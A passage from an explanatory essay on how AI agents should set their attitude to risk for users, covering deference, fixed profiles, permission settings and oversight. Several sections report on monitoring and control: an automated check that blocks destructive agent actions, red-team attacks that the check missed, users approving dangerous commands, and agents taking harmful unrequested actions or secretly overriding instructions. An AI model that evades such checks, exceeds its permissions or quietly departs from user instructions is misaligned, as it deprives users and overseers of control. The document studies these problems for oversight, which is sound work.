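She supports the principle with the example of a carpool driver who discovers that the seatbelts in the back of her car don't work. The driver would need everyone's permission to drive them without seatbelts, but not to be late because she was fixing them, even if every passenger would have preferred to ride with the broken seatbelts. Caution seems to be the default, and only a departure from it needs consent.

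Buchak contrasts this with buying ice cream for a friend whose tastes she doesn't know. Neither chocolate nor vanilla is the default, so a faint memory that he once chose vanilla is enough reason to buy it. She thinks taking a risk on someone else's behalf requires better evidence. That requirement would rule out most defaults based on a user's sex, age and height, which are poor predictors of attitude to risk.

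Clatterbuck and colleagues object that people can also complain about gains they never had a chance to make. If a planner invests more cautiously than his client would, the client is less likely to lose her savings but also less likely to become rich. Assuming that the missed chance matters less than a loss is already strongly risk-averse. In Nate's case, the popular restaurant is worth 6 to him on average, given a 60% chance of a table, but under the Risk Principle his agent would book the restaurant worth 4.

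The seatbelt case doesn't answer this objection, because it compares a serious injury with a short delay. Even a risk-neutral driver might fix the seatbelts first. A better test would involve a possible gain and loss of similar kinds, as with savings, where the intuition that caution needs no permission is much weaker. Buchak herself writes, "I do not know why there is an asymmetry here".

Buchak has since tried to explain it. According to Thoma, she has argued that a person's possible future selves have competing claims, and that those who would be worst off deserve the most concern. Thoma replies that this argument would seem to favour caution even when we know the person is bold. In a July 2026 talk, Buchak (2026) again linked risky choices for another person to the fair distribution of benefits and burdens, and offered a framework for both known and unknown attitudes to risk.

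Caution can also be the wrong default for people in desperate situations. Hecht (2021) argues in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices* that it is sometimes permissible to take a gamble for someone else even if the safe option has higher expected utility. She finds this easiest to justify when every option is bad. On Thoma's reading of Hecht, the gamble must offer a chance of lifting the person to a minimally decent life. An agent that always chose the safe option could deny a user their only chance of such a life.

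The Risk Principle is therefore most convincing for a new agent that might do serious and irreversible harm before it can consult its user. For most other decisions, the agent can ask. A developer who sells one agent to everybody can't choose its attitude to risk by asking, because users will give different answers. Clatterbuck and colleagues say that Buchak would defer to the most cautious reasonable person in a group. But in her climate paper, she considers a similar rule and declines to endorse it, partly because it may ignore everyone who is less cautious.

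### One user or all of them

The discussion so far has assumed that an agent acts for its user. Thoma questions this assumption with what she calls the *moral proxy problem*. An agent may stand in for the individual who would otherwise have made the decision, or for the designer or regulator who determines how thousands of agents decide. She argues that the right attitude to risk can depend on whom the agent stands in for.

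Thoma's example is an automated rescue centre that can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will save one person for certain. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Going to the second would save 1.5 lives on average, but she thinks a human coordinator could reasonably choose the first. This seems even clearer if the chance of saving three is 34%, which still gives a slightly higher average of 1.02.

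Suppose a designer has to set one policy for a hundred such choices, with independent results. Always choosing the first accident saves exactly 100 people. With even odds, always choosing the second saves 150 on average, and the chance of saving fewer than 100 is below 0.5%. The cautious policy now looks unreasonable. Thoma points out that before there were artificial agents, usually nobody controlled enough of these decisions to have to choose for all of them together.

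The same reasoning applies to money. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750. They put its average gain at $250, but the correct figure is $125 (half of $1,000 minus half of $750). They expect many people would refuse one such bet but accept a hundred. The last column of this table applies Kate's rule of squaring probabilities to the total result.

| Number of bets | Average total gain | Chance of an overall loss | Value to Kate |
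|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $125 | 50% | −$312.50 |
| 10 | $1,250 | 38% | about −$290 |
| 100 | $12,500 | 7% | about $7,570 |

Kate would refuse one bet but accept any package of 16 or more. If her agent will face a hundred of these bets, and she can afford a losing streak, her own attitude to risk supports taking them all. An agent that applied her caution to each bet separately would refuse every one, and she would miss an average gain of $12,500. Her agent should therefore apply her attitude to the whole series when it can foresee one. This reasoning holds only if the results are largely independent. If a single coin decided all hundred bets, she would have a 50% chance of losing $75,000.

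If a designer has a hundred users who each face the bet once, the designer can be 93% sure that the users will gain money as a group. But about half of them will lose $750 each, and the winners won't compensate them. Kate still faces a single toss, which is worth −$312.50 to her no matter how many other users face the same bet. Thoma likewise argues about her own cases that the designer's policy doesn't change the odds or outcomes any individual faces, so a risk-averse individual has no reason to endorse it.

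She would have a reason if the users shared their results. Each would then receive a hundredth of the total, averaging $125 with a 7% chance of a loss, and Kate would value her share at about $76. But people can't share missed flights or ruined weddings this way, and most users of an investment agent haven't agreed to share their profits.

The designer's perspective is therefore most persuasive when the total matters, as when a rescue service wants to save as many lives as possible. It is much less persuasive when each result belongs to a different user. If a developer made every investment agent risk-neutral because customers would gain more in total, the developer would be treating their savings as a single fund.

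Thoma thinks both perspectives have drawbacks. If agents follow individuals' caution, they may be almost certain to produce worse results overall than they could have. If they follow the designer's policy, companies and governments gain control over choices that people used to make for themselves, and users have to live with decisions they wouldn't have endorsed. It may also be unfair to hold either party responsible for decisions that make sense only from the other's perspective. In a shorter article on the problem, Thoma writes that the right answer may vary with the context.

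### Risks to other people

Deference is hardest to defend when an agent puts other people at risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a passenger who is very risk-averse about being late. Her automated car drives 30 miles per hour over the speed limit because it calculates that this gives her the best chance of arriving on time.

The car endangers others because its user is cautious. It is set to give great weight to her being late and too little to the people it might hit. Blocking only very bold settings wouldn't prevent this. The developer has to limit the danger the car may create for others, whatever the user's attitude to her own risks.

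A user's authority over her own risks doesn't extend to pedestrians, who haven't agreed to the risk from her speeding car and could be injured. Clatterbuck and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's condition that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Ordinary traffic can meet this condition because pedestrians also rely on buses, deliveries and ambulances, but they gain nothing when a stranger's car speeds to a meeting.

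Users may prefer a common limit. Thoma describes an argument by Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller that if owners could set their cars' ethics, each might choose a selfish setting even though all would prefer that everyone chose an altruistic one. A mandatory setting could then give them the outcome they all prefer. This justification is easier to accept than the one for a risk-neutral investment agent, because each user gains from the others' restraint.

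Agents can also affect other people without injuring anyone. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare this effect to traffic in Chicago, which sometimes moves at 20 miles per hour over the limit, so cautious drivers have to speed to keep up. If many agents bid boldly for flats or shares, people who dislike risk may have to do the same or drop out. No single user causes this, so a developer or regulator is better placed to notice and limit it.

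Limits that protect only the user are more controversial. Clatterbuck and colleagues ask whether a developer could responsibly offer an investment assistant so risk-seeking that it put everything into lottery tickets or fashionable cryptocurrencies. They argue that developers have a duty to take care not to expose users to unreasonable risks, and that this duty may sometimes apply even if the user made an informed choice. Developers also have an interest in such limits, since a reckless agent can damage their reputation and expose them to legal claims.

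These interests may justify refusing to build such an assistant, just as an adviser may turn away a client. They don't justify accepting the user's instructions and then secretly investing more cautiously. Unless the user knows about the limit, she will think her money is at more risk than it is, and she won't know to look for another product or make the investment herself.

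## Designs that combine matching and choice

A developer can combine a proxy that matches the user with a fixed menu of options. For example, the agent can learn from its user within limits, or the developer can use a questionnaire to pick the user's option from the menu. These designs differ in how much of the agent's attitude to risk the user can change.

### Seven degrees of developer influence

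Clatterbuck and colleagues list seven designs, in order from the least developer influence to the most.

| Design | Where the agent's attitude to risk comes from | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|
| Pure deference | The agent tries to predict what the user would do | Everything, through what she tells or shows the agent |
| Deference with guardrails | The same, but the developer rules out unreasonable attitudes | Everything inside the limits |
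| Partly calibrated default | The agent starts from a default and moves some way towards the user | How far the agent moves from the default |
| Demographic calibration | The agent adopts an attitude common in the user's group | Only the personal details she gives |
| Menu of fixed agents | The developer fixes each agent's attitude | Which agent she uses |
| Fixed attitudes that vary by context | The developer sets an attitude for each domain and level of stakes | Only which tasks she hands over |
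| One fixed profile | The developer sets one attitude for everything | Only whether she uses the agent |

A design can give the developer more influence and also give users more control. Demographic calibration comes before the menu on the list, presumably because the developer takes the risk attitude from population data instead of choosing it. But a woman who became more willing to take risks could pick a different agent from a menu, while demographic calibration would still give her the same agent because she would belong to the same group.

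A partly calibrated default responds to the user but can still get her decisions wrong. Suppose an agent starts risk-neutral and moves halfway towards its user. A diner who raises probabilities to the power of 1.5 values the popular restaurant at about 3.5, so she prefers the safe one, which is worth 4. Her agent uses an exponent of 1.25, values the popular restaurant at about 4.2 and books it. The agent would get Kate's booking right, because she is so cautious that even half her caution is enough to favour the safe restaurant.

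Developers can also combine these designs, as Tesla plans to do with its driving profiles.

### Five classes of user

Clatterbuck and colleagues propose a combined design in which the developer asks each user to rate her willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, places her in one of five classes and assigns her a ready-made agent. They illustrate the classes by how early a user in each might arrive for an international flight.

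| Answer | Class | Arrival before the flight |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Extreme risk aversion | 6 hours |
| 2–3 | Additional risk aversion | 4 hours |
| 4–6 | Default (average aversion) | 3 hours |
| 7–8 | Additional risk love | 2 hours |
| 9–10 | Extreme risk love | 1 hour |

The developer connects the classes to decisions by labeling possible actions from extremely safe to extremely risky. Experts could assign the labels, or the developer could derive them from data, for instance by ranking actions by risk premium.

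The agent can then learn from its user, but only within a domain. If a user in the 2–3 class keeps choosing slightly riskier flights, her agent takes more risk with travel but not with her savings. The agent can also ask whether a layover was too long, too short or just right. If her behaviour differs greatly from her answer, she may get a different profile.

The classes are broad. Users who answer 4 and 6 both get the default agent, but under Dohmen and colleagues' conversion of ratings into coefficients, the certainty equivalent of a coin toss that pays $100 or $10 is about $25 for the first user and about $41 for the second. If the agent uses the value for an answer of 5, about $32, it will accept a sure $35 for both of them, although the user who answered 6 would rather toss the coin. The labels can also mislead, since an answer of 7 counts as "risk love" but converts to a coefficient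 of about 0.2, which is still slightly risk-averse.

The proposal uses a menu of agents, but the user doesn't choose from it. She answers a general question, perhaps without knowing that changing her answer from 6 to 7 would cut her time at the airport by an hour. For her choice to be informed, the developer would have to show her the assigned agent and the alternatives, and let her switch.

### Can five classes beat fine calibration?

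Clatterbuck and colleagues predict that classes may work better than individual learning when the data are noisy. A finely calibrated model tends to overfit such data, treating random errors as part of the user's attitude.

A simple calculation illustrates when they would be right. Suppose users' true attitudes lie on a single scale, in a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Let r be the reliability of the measure (not a coefficient of risk aversion). The measured results then have a variance of 1/r, of which (1 − r)/r is random error. The table shows the average squared difference between an agent's attitude and its user's.

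| Method | Expected squared error | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the raw measurement | (1 − r)/r | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Give everyone the average | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pull each measurement towards the average | 1 − r | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Three equal-sized classes | about 1 − 0.79r | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Five equal-sized classes | about 1 − 0.90r | 0.55 | 0.28 |

If a user scores 2 on a scale with a reliability of 0.5, raw copying gives her an agent set at 2. But extreme scores tend to include errors in the same direction, so the best estimate of her true attitude is 0.5 × 2 = 1. With three classes, she gets the same agent as everyone else in the top third, set at that group's average true attitude of 0.77.

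Three classes work better than copying the raw measurements if the reliability is below about 0.69, and five classes work better below about 0.76. The overfitting argument is therefore correct for an agent that uses each measurement without correcting it. But no number of classes works better than pulling each measurement towards the average, which corrects for noise and keeps the differences within a class.

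This correction is a standard statistical method. *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* estimates people's risk aversion separately for each person, for everyone together, and with individual and group estimates informing each other. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to language models in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. They describe each user by a few weights on scoring functions learned from many users, so they need to estimate only the weights for a new user. After five answers from a new user, this method predicted preferences better than one model for everybody, while a separate model for each user did poorly. These results are about preferences for the style of answers, and many of the users were simulated. But after 15 comparisons each, 28 volunteers preferred the personalised answers to GPT-4o's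 standard ones 67% of the time.

Classes need the same correction. The calculation assumes that the developer sets each class at its members' average true attitude. If the developer uses their average raw measurement instead, the error with three classes is 0.71 at a reliability of 0.61, the figure for self-ratings, compared with 0.64 for raw copying. Uncorrected classes are never the best option, because giving everyone the average is better below a reliability of 0.5 and raw copying is better above it. The agent for people who answer 0 or 1 should therefore be less extreme than their answers suggest.

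The prediction does better when the two methods use different measures. Three classes based on self-ratings have an error of about 0.52, and five have an error of about 0.45. A single behavioural task has a reliability of only 0.25, so even corrected calibration has an error of 0.75. The classes have the lower error because the self-rating is more reliable than the task, not because they are coarse. With three independent repetitions of the task, corrected calibration would have a lower error than three classes, and with four it would have a lower error than five.

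This comparison assumes that ratings and tasks measure the same attitude. If they did, their reliabilities would imply a correlation of about 0.39 between them, but Bagaïni and colleagues found 0.1 or less.

### Reasons to accept a worse match

The calculation measures only how closely an agent matches its user. The proposal also makes agents easier to understand and test, because a developer can describe five agents to users and publish a meaningful record for each. This is rarely possible when agents are calibrated one by one.

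Gaining these advantages may reduce accuracy only slightly. A developer could make the best corrected estimate of a user's attitude and then assign her the nearest of five tested agents. With a reliability of 0.61, equal-sized classes would raise the expected error from 0.39 to 0.45. *Categorisation of continuous risk factors in epidemiological publications* points out that larger groups in the middle are more efficient for data that follow a bell curve, so better class boundaries would reduce the loss. The proposal's default class, which includes the most common answer, is roughly such a group.

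The agents also have to behave differently from one another. In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) present an algorithm that builds a small set of language models so that, for any weighting of goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness, at least one model is nearly optimal. Across four tasks, the largest sets they report had three to six models. They suggest such a set could serve as a menu for users who can't state their own weights.

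They also show that a menu of evenly spaced settings can include options that barely differ. In one example with two goals, a model that weighted them equally gave almost the same answer as a model that considered only one of them. Weights of about 0.70 and 0.30 produced a distinct third answer. Their work doesn't cover attitudes to risk, but a developer who spaced five agents evenly by coefficient could have the same problem. It would be better to choose agents that make different decisions on the tasks users will delegate.

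Developers could also derive the classes from data. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) describes a method that groups users by their feedback, learns one model for each group and repeatedly revises both. This avoids estimating each person's preferences first, which is unreliable when there is little feedback. But the classes still have to capture real differences between users. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) reports that, in a test on predicting which film a user would choose next, having too few groups limited personalisation, and the gains depended on how well the researchers had grouped the users.

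Change over time is harder for a class system to handle. An agent that adjusts continuously to its user can become slightly more cautious each year, whereas a class system changes her agent abruptly when she crosses a boundary. Because answers are noisy, asking the question again can also reclassify people who haven't changed. For example, a drop from 7 to 6 would add an hour to a user's wait at the airport. A developer should therefore combine a new answer with earlier ones before changing a user's class, and tell her about the change.

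### How many hours early?

Even a perfectly reliable answer to the general question wouldn't determine when to arrive at the airport. That also depends on how likely delays are, how much the user dislikes waiting and what she would lose by missing the flight. Suppose Nate and Kate would each pay $20 to avoid an hour of waiting, and the table below shows the chance of missing a flight for each arrival time. Nate is risk-neutral. Kate squares the probability of catching the flight, so she treats a 2% chance of missing it as if it were about 4%. The last four columns show the total cost of waiting and of possibly missing the flight, for a routine flight that would cost $400 to miss and an important one that would cost $4,000.

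| Arrival | Chance of missing | Nate, routine | Kate, routine | Nate, important | Kate, important |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10% | $60 | $96 | $420 | $780 |
| 2 hours | 2% | $48 | $56 | $120 | $198 |
| 3 hours | 0.5% | $62 | $64 | $80 | $100 |
| 4 hours | 0.1% | $80 | $81 | $84 | $88 |
| 6 hours | 0% | $120 | $120 | $120 | $120 |

Nate and Kate should both arrive two hours before the routine flight, despite their different attitudes to risk. For the important flight, Nate should arrive three hours early and Kate four. Kate would want to arrive six hours early only if missing the flight would cost her more than about $20,000. An agent that used the same number of hours for every flight would therefore not match either person's attitude to risk.

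Clatterbuck and colleagues offer the table as an example, and a developer could replace its hours with a rule for weighing outcomes. They suggest that the most cautious action could be the one chosen by assuming a result at the worst 5% of the distribution. The agent's behavior depends heavily on the exact rule. If it considers only the result at the 5% boundary, it ignores the 2% chance of missing the flight and arrives two hours early, however important the flight is, which leaves less time for the important flight than Nate would. If it instead uses the average of the worst 5% of results, it arrives four hours before the routine flight and six hours before the important one.

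The general question may also measure the wrong attitude. If answers to it correlate at 0.5 with people's attitudes to travel risks, even the best correction leaves an error of 0.75, and three classes leave 0.80, only a fifth less than giving everyone the average agent. The true correlation may be higher, though, because random errors in the answers lower the measured one.

A developer could instead ask users how willing they are to take risks when travelling. Bagaïni and colleagues found that self-ratings for particular domains had reliabilities between 0.52 and 0.66, so a specific question need not be much noisier than a general one. The agent could start from a user's answer, learn from her trips and work out when she should arrive at the airport for each flight. It could also show her that time before acting on it. If the agent had allowed two hours before a flight to a wedding, she could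 ask for four, whatever her questionnaire answer.

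## Oversight under each approach

If an agent tells its user what time it plans to get her to the airport, she can correct that decision before the agent acts on it. But an agent that makes hundreds of decisions a day can't show her all of them, and she may not be able to judge the ones she sees. Developers therefore have to test agents and monitor them in use, and auditors, regulators and courts have to be able to examine them from outside. How much each overseer can do depends partly on whether the agent is calibrated to one user or has a fixed profile that many users share.

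### Permission settings and risk profiles

Most controls that users have today are permission settings. Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, asked the user to approve each action by default. The user could write a rule that let certain commands run without approval, or turn off the approval requests altogether.

Such settings don't determine which risks the agent takes among the actions they allow. Suppose Nate and Kate each run an online shop and ask a coding agent to make its pages load faster. Both let the agent edit any file in the project, and both require it to ask before touching the customer database. These settings allow the agent to make a small repair that is certain to save 0.4 seconds per page, or to spend the same time on a rewrite that has an even chance of saving a full second or nothing. The odds and relative payoffs are the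 same as those of the two restaurants, so Nate would want the rewrite and Kate the repair.

A risk profile can't replace a permission setting, because even a cautious agent will run a destructive command that it believes is harmless. A rule requiring the agent to ask before accessing the database would still stop it.

A bold user may also want strict permissions. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source general-purpose agent, for five everyday tasks. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

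| Task | Trust | Wish to be asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which version of an assignment to submit | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The assignment had the highest stakes, but the students could check the agent's answer before submitting it. The email went to another person, and the students couldn't take it back. All 20 named the missing confirmation step as the riskiest part of the email task. One had told the agent to send the email and still thought "there should exist a guardrail". Pochampally and colleagues call this *delegation regret*, meaning that the user thinks the agent did the work well enough but wishes it hadn't acted without her authorisation.

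The email task differed from the others in several ways, so it's unclear which difference mattered most. It also had the lowest success rating (3.70, against at least 4.30 for the others), so some of the distrust may reflect worse results. Even so, a developer shouldn't assume that a user who accepts large gambles with her savings would let an agent send emails without showing her first. She might want a say over what goes out in her name for reasons unrelated to risk.

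Pochampally and colleagues recommend letting users set permissions by type of action, so that an agent, for instance, always asks before sending an email but never before searching a folder. They warn that too many options could lead people to allow or forbid everything.

### What people say they want and what they check

People usually want to delegate part of a task to AI, rather than all or none of it. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI and asked them about nine tasks, each from a different area of life. In 15.0% of answers, people wanted an AI system to do the entire task, and in 16.0% they wanted it to do none of it. On a scale from 1 to 5, they trusted a team of a human and an AI (3.43) about as much as a human worker (3.41), and more than an AI agent alone (3.02).

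Many survey respondents wanted the AI to do much of the work while they kept the final decision. One would let an agent find and coordinate appointment times but wanted it to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Yet only 8.8% of the usable written answers included an explicit request to review, approve or overrule what the AI did. Some people may have taken this for granted, and others may not think of it until an agent acts without asking. Respondents most often wanted the AI to do everything when the task involved communication (25.3% of answers), although the students in the OpenClaw experiment were most eager to approve an email. The respondents were imagining an AI that could do the whole task, whereas the students had just watched a real agent send a message.

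Users who want to approve actions don't necessarily check them carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of these requests were probably for safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't show that users were careless. To test how carefully people check requests, Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. At some point in each session, the experimenters changed the text of one request to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests.

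An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. In August 2026, Anthropic made this check the default for most individual and team subscribers, so Claude Code no longer asks them about each action. The check tries to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's systems. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

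Anthropic benefits commercially if people let its agent work uninterrupted. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than real users. But many real users had also stopped checking individual actions, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. Among real sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety system, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own settings, so the difference may be partly due to the kinds of people and projects that used each one.

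The automated check is a permission setting that the developer largely controls. It may prevent more accidents than a tired user would, but it doesn't adjust to the user's attitude to risk. Nate and Kate would get the same check, which would probably allow both the repair and the rewrite.

### From approving to interrupting

People can also oversee an agent by watching it and stepping in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. At the time, Claude Code still asked for approval by default. Newer users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns and more experienced users in about 9%, where a turn is the period from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

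Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening when necessary. That is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions within a few months are unusually heavy users, who may have harder projects or may have worked differently from the start.

Most interruptions don't seem to be about risk either. In 32% of cases, people interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing technical context, and in 17% because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. The other common reasons were that they already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. Some of the corrections may have been about risky decisions, but the categories don't separate those from corrections of ordinary mistakes.

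Users may have more influence over risk when they review a plan. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to perform individual actions. Kate can't see from a request to edit a file that the agent has chosen a rewrite with an even chance of achieving nothing, but she could see it from a good plan. Claude Code also stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and its most common reason for stopping (35%) was to offer a choice between approaches. If it included the odds for each approach, Kate could correct the risks it takes as well as its methods.

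Users of both designs can benefit from making the choice themselves. A proxy agent can treat the user's choice as new information about her attitude to risk, while an off-the-shelf tool can follow it for the current task without changing its risk profile.

### Asking after a bad result

A user can also correct the policy behind an agent's decisions by answering the check-ins mentioned earlier, in which the agent gives the odds of a bad result and asks whether to keep taking such risks. The example from Clatterbuck and colleagues begins, "This outcome had a 20% chance of happening". The user's answer can teach the agent more than a rating of the result would.

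Suppose an agent books a connecting flight that is $60 cheaper than a safe alternative but carries a 20% chance of a missed connection, which would cost the user $200. If the user misses the connection and the agent asks for a rating, Nate and Kate might both give it 1 out of 10. Those ratings would give the agent no new information, since it already had the information that they dislike missing flights.

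At a check-in, the user judges the gamble instead of the result. Nate should tell the agent to continue, because the gamble gains him $60 − 0.2 × $200 = $20 on average. Kate squares the 80% chance of making the connection, which gives it a weight of 0.64. She would lose $140 overall if she missed the connection, and making it is $200 better, so the gamble is worth −$140 + 0.64 × $200 = −$12 to her and she should tell the agent to stop. If users value every dollar equally, the answer indicates whether the exponent a user applies to the chance of making the connection is below about 1.6 (continue) or above it (stop). A single answer can therefore distinguish two users who would give the same rating.

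This works only if the 20% is accurate. If the real chance of missing the connection was 40%, the gamble loses $20 on average, and even Nate would refuse it if he knew. But he might approve it because he trusted the agent's figure. No user takes enough trips to check such estimates, but a developer can check them by pooling them across users. If they are accurate, about a fifth of the events that its agents gave a 20% chance should happen.

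Kate's answer may also reflect her anger at having just missed a flight. The agent could test for this by sometimes asking the same question after a similar gamble has succeeded. If she approves of the gamble when it succeeds and rejects it when it fails, her answers reflect the results more than her attitude to risk.

A proxy agent can recalibrate itself once it has a reliable answer. An off-the-shelf tool can't, but it can point the user to a more cautious tool on the menu. In either case, a check-in comes too late to prevent the loss that prompted it, so decisions with irreversible consequences still need a permission setting or a question beforehand.

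### A supervisor with 0.2 seconds

Giving a person the job of supervising an automated system doesn't ensure that they can do it. One night in March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed a pedestrian crossing the road. Clatterbuck and colleagues reconstruct the crash from press reports and an investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board.

The system detected something ahead 5.6 seconds before the impact but didn't alert the test driver, Rafaela Vasquez. It then reclassified the object several times, as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact. Vasquez grabbed the wheel with 0.02 seconds left, when the car was travelling at 39 miles per hour. At that speed, a car covers about 3.5 metres in 0.2 seconds.

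The safety board named the driver's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. She has said she was only listening to a programme on her personal phone and was looking at her work phone, where Uber had told her to monitor messages. Uber says she was supposed to do so only when she wasn't driving. She also believed that an automatic braking system would help in an emergency, but Uber had disabled it. The board found that this system would probably have prevented the crash, and its chair criticised Uber's "inadequate safety culture". Vasquez was the only party to face criminal charges, and later pleaded guilty to a lesser offence.

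She had driven the same route more than 70 times. People who watch a system work well for hours tend to stop watching closely, which is known as automation complacency. The testers who refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on may have had the same problem. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that Uber, unlike an individual driver, could reasonably have been expected to anticipate this complacency.

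They warn that developers of AI agents may be tempted to avoid liability in a similar way, by asking users to approve a plan at the last second. Suppose an investment agent spends an hour analysing a trade and then gives its user ten seconds to approve it before the price changes. The user is nominally in control, but she can't examine the reasons for the trade or compare it with an alternative. To supervise the agent properly, she needs enough time and information to reach a different decision, and the agent needs a safe default in case she doesn't answer.

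Calibration could make users more complacent. If a proxy agent has spent a year making the choices a user would have made, she has less and less reason to look closely at the next one. A user who has chosen a tool knows that it doesn't fit her exactly, which might keep her more alert, though nobody seems to have compared how alert users stay under the two designs.

### Testing five agents or a million

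A developer with five fixed profiles can test each one on the same simulated tasks before release. Everyone who uses a profile benefits from these tests and adds to its track record. Calibrated agents have no such shared record.

The difference is greatest for rare failures. By the earlier calculation, comparing how often two agents destroy an important file can take about 47,000 tasks per agent. Testing five profiles would take about 235,000 simulated tasks, while testing a million calibrated agents separately would take about 47 billion.

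But the developer may not have to. Suppose calibration changes only one number, such as the exponent that Kate applies to probabilities, and the developer allows values from 0.5 to 3. The developer could test 11 versions of the agent, at steps of 0.25. If behaviour changed smoothly between versions, the developer would have good evidence about the agents in between. The developer could also check the accuracy of the agents' probability estimates across all users, since the estimates shouldn't depend on anyone's attitude to risk.

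This shortcut is much less reliable if users calibrate their agents with free text, or if the developer trains a separate model for each user. Either method can change more than the agent's attitude to risk. For example, a risk-averse persona led models to bid too low in auctions. A simple setting may match users less closely, but it gives the developer far fewer possibilities to test.

The automated check in Claude Code shows how testing a shared component can help every user. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting simulated attacks into records of coding sessions to see which ones the check missed. Anthropic used the results to improve the check for everyone who relied on it. Across all the attacks, including a set that Anthropic never saw, the share that the check missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so these figures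 don't show how often the check fails in ordinary use.

Even a thoroughly tested profile needs monitoring after release. Anthropic argues that how independently an agent works depends on the model, the user and the product together, so pre-release tests cannot fully predict it. For example, a "cautious" coding agent may behave much less cautiously than it did in testing if its user has switched off all permission requests and gives it tasks that the developer never simulated.

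Monitoring can be difficult even for the company that makes the model. When other businesses build agents on Anthropic's models, Anthropic sees individual actions but has no reliable way to link them into complete sessions. It could see an agent buy shares without seeing that this was the tenth attempt to recover a loss. An outside auditor would therefore need records from both the model's maker and the business that runs the agent. An auditor of a proxy agent may also have to see the user's finances and past choices to judge whether the agent took the right risks for her.

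### When shared agents fail together

A small number of profiles is easier to test, but a flaw that the tests miss can affect everyone who uses those profiles. Suppose a million people use investment agents, and each agent has a 1% chance of making a disastrous mistake in any year. If the mistakes are independent, about 10,000 people will be affected each year, rarely more than a few hundred above or below that. If all the agents make the same mistake in the same circumstances, nobody will be affected in most years, but about once a century all million people will be affected at the same time.

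The average is 10,000 a year in both cases, so an auditor can't tell from an agent's average failure rate which kind of risk it carries. The auditor would also have to test many copies of the agent in the same crisis and measure how often they fail together.

Agents that act together can also cause the crisis. Suppose agents with the cautious profile on a menu sell their shares when the market falls by 10%, moderate agents at 20% and aggressive agents at 30%. If a third of the menu's million users have the cautious profile, their agents' sales could push prices down far enough to make the moderate agents sell too. Calibrated agents would have many different thresholds, so their sales would be more spread out. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite the sudden crashes in markets dominated by high-frequency trading as an example of what fast, numerous and correlated systems can cause.

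Calibration offers only partial protection because it varies the agents' attitudes to risk but not their beliefs. If a million proxy agents run on the same model and it mistakes a news report for a bankruptcy announcement, Nate's and Kate's agents may both sell. To reduce this danger, a developer would have to use different models or sources of information, or have agents wait for confirmation before large trades.

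Shared failures are easier to oversee because people notice them. If a thousand users of the same profile lose money on the same morning, the developer will probably investigate and can correct the profile for all of them. When calibrated agents fail in different ways, though, each failure may look like bad luck or the result of the user's own attitude to risk.

### Catching drift and updates

A new model can change the decisions an agent makes under a fixed profile, so the developer can keep a standard set of tasks, run every new version through it and compare the decisions with the old version's. The comparison should cover individual cases as well as totals. When Apollo Research tested the improved check on the attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the check caught about half of those it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. An agent could likewise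 take the intended amount of risk on average after an update and still become reckless with one kind of task.

These tests don't reveal changes in the user. If Kate becomes bolder, the cautious tool she chose will stay the same, and she will have to notice for herself that it no longer suits her. The regular summary suggested earlier would help if it also showed what the other tools on the menu would have done differently.

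With a proxy agent, the developer can save each user's calibration choices and test every new version of the agent against them. If a user's agent matched 12 of her 13 choices before an update and only 8 afterwards, the developer can postpone the update for her or ask her new questions. Software could run this test for millions of users without anyone reading their profiles. But if a user's attitude to risk has changed since calibration, the test will only show whether the agent still follows her old one.

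A proxy agent that learns continuously from its user can also drift because of how it learns. The obvious source of data is the user's approvals, which are plentiful and take no extra work to collect. However, the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86.4% of the clearly dangerous commands. An agent that treated these approvals as preferences would infer that the testers were willing to run such commands. It would also take more risks as a session went on and its user paid less attention.

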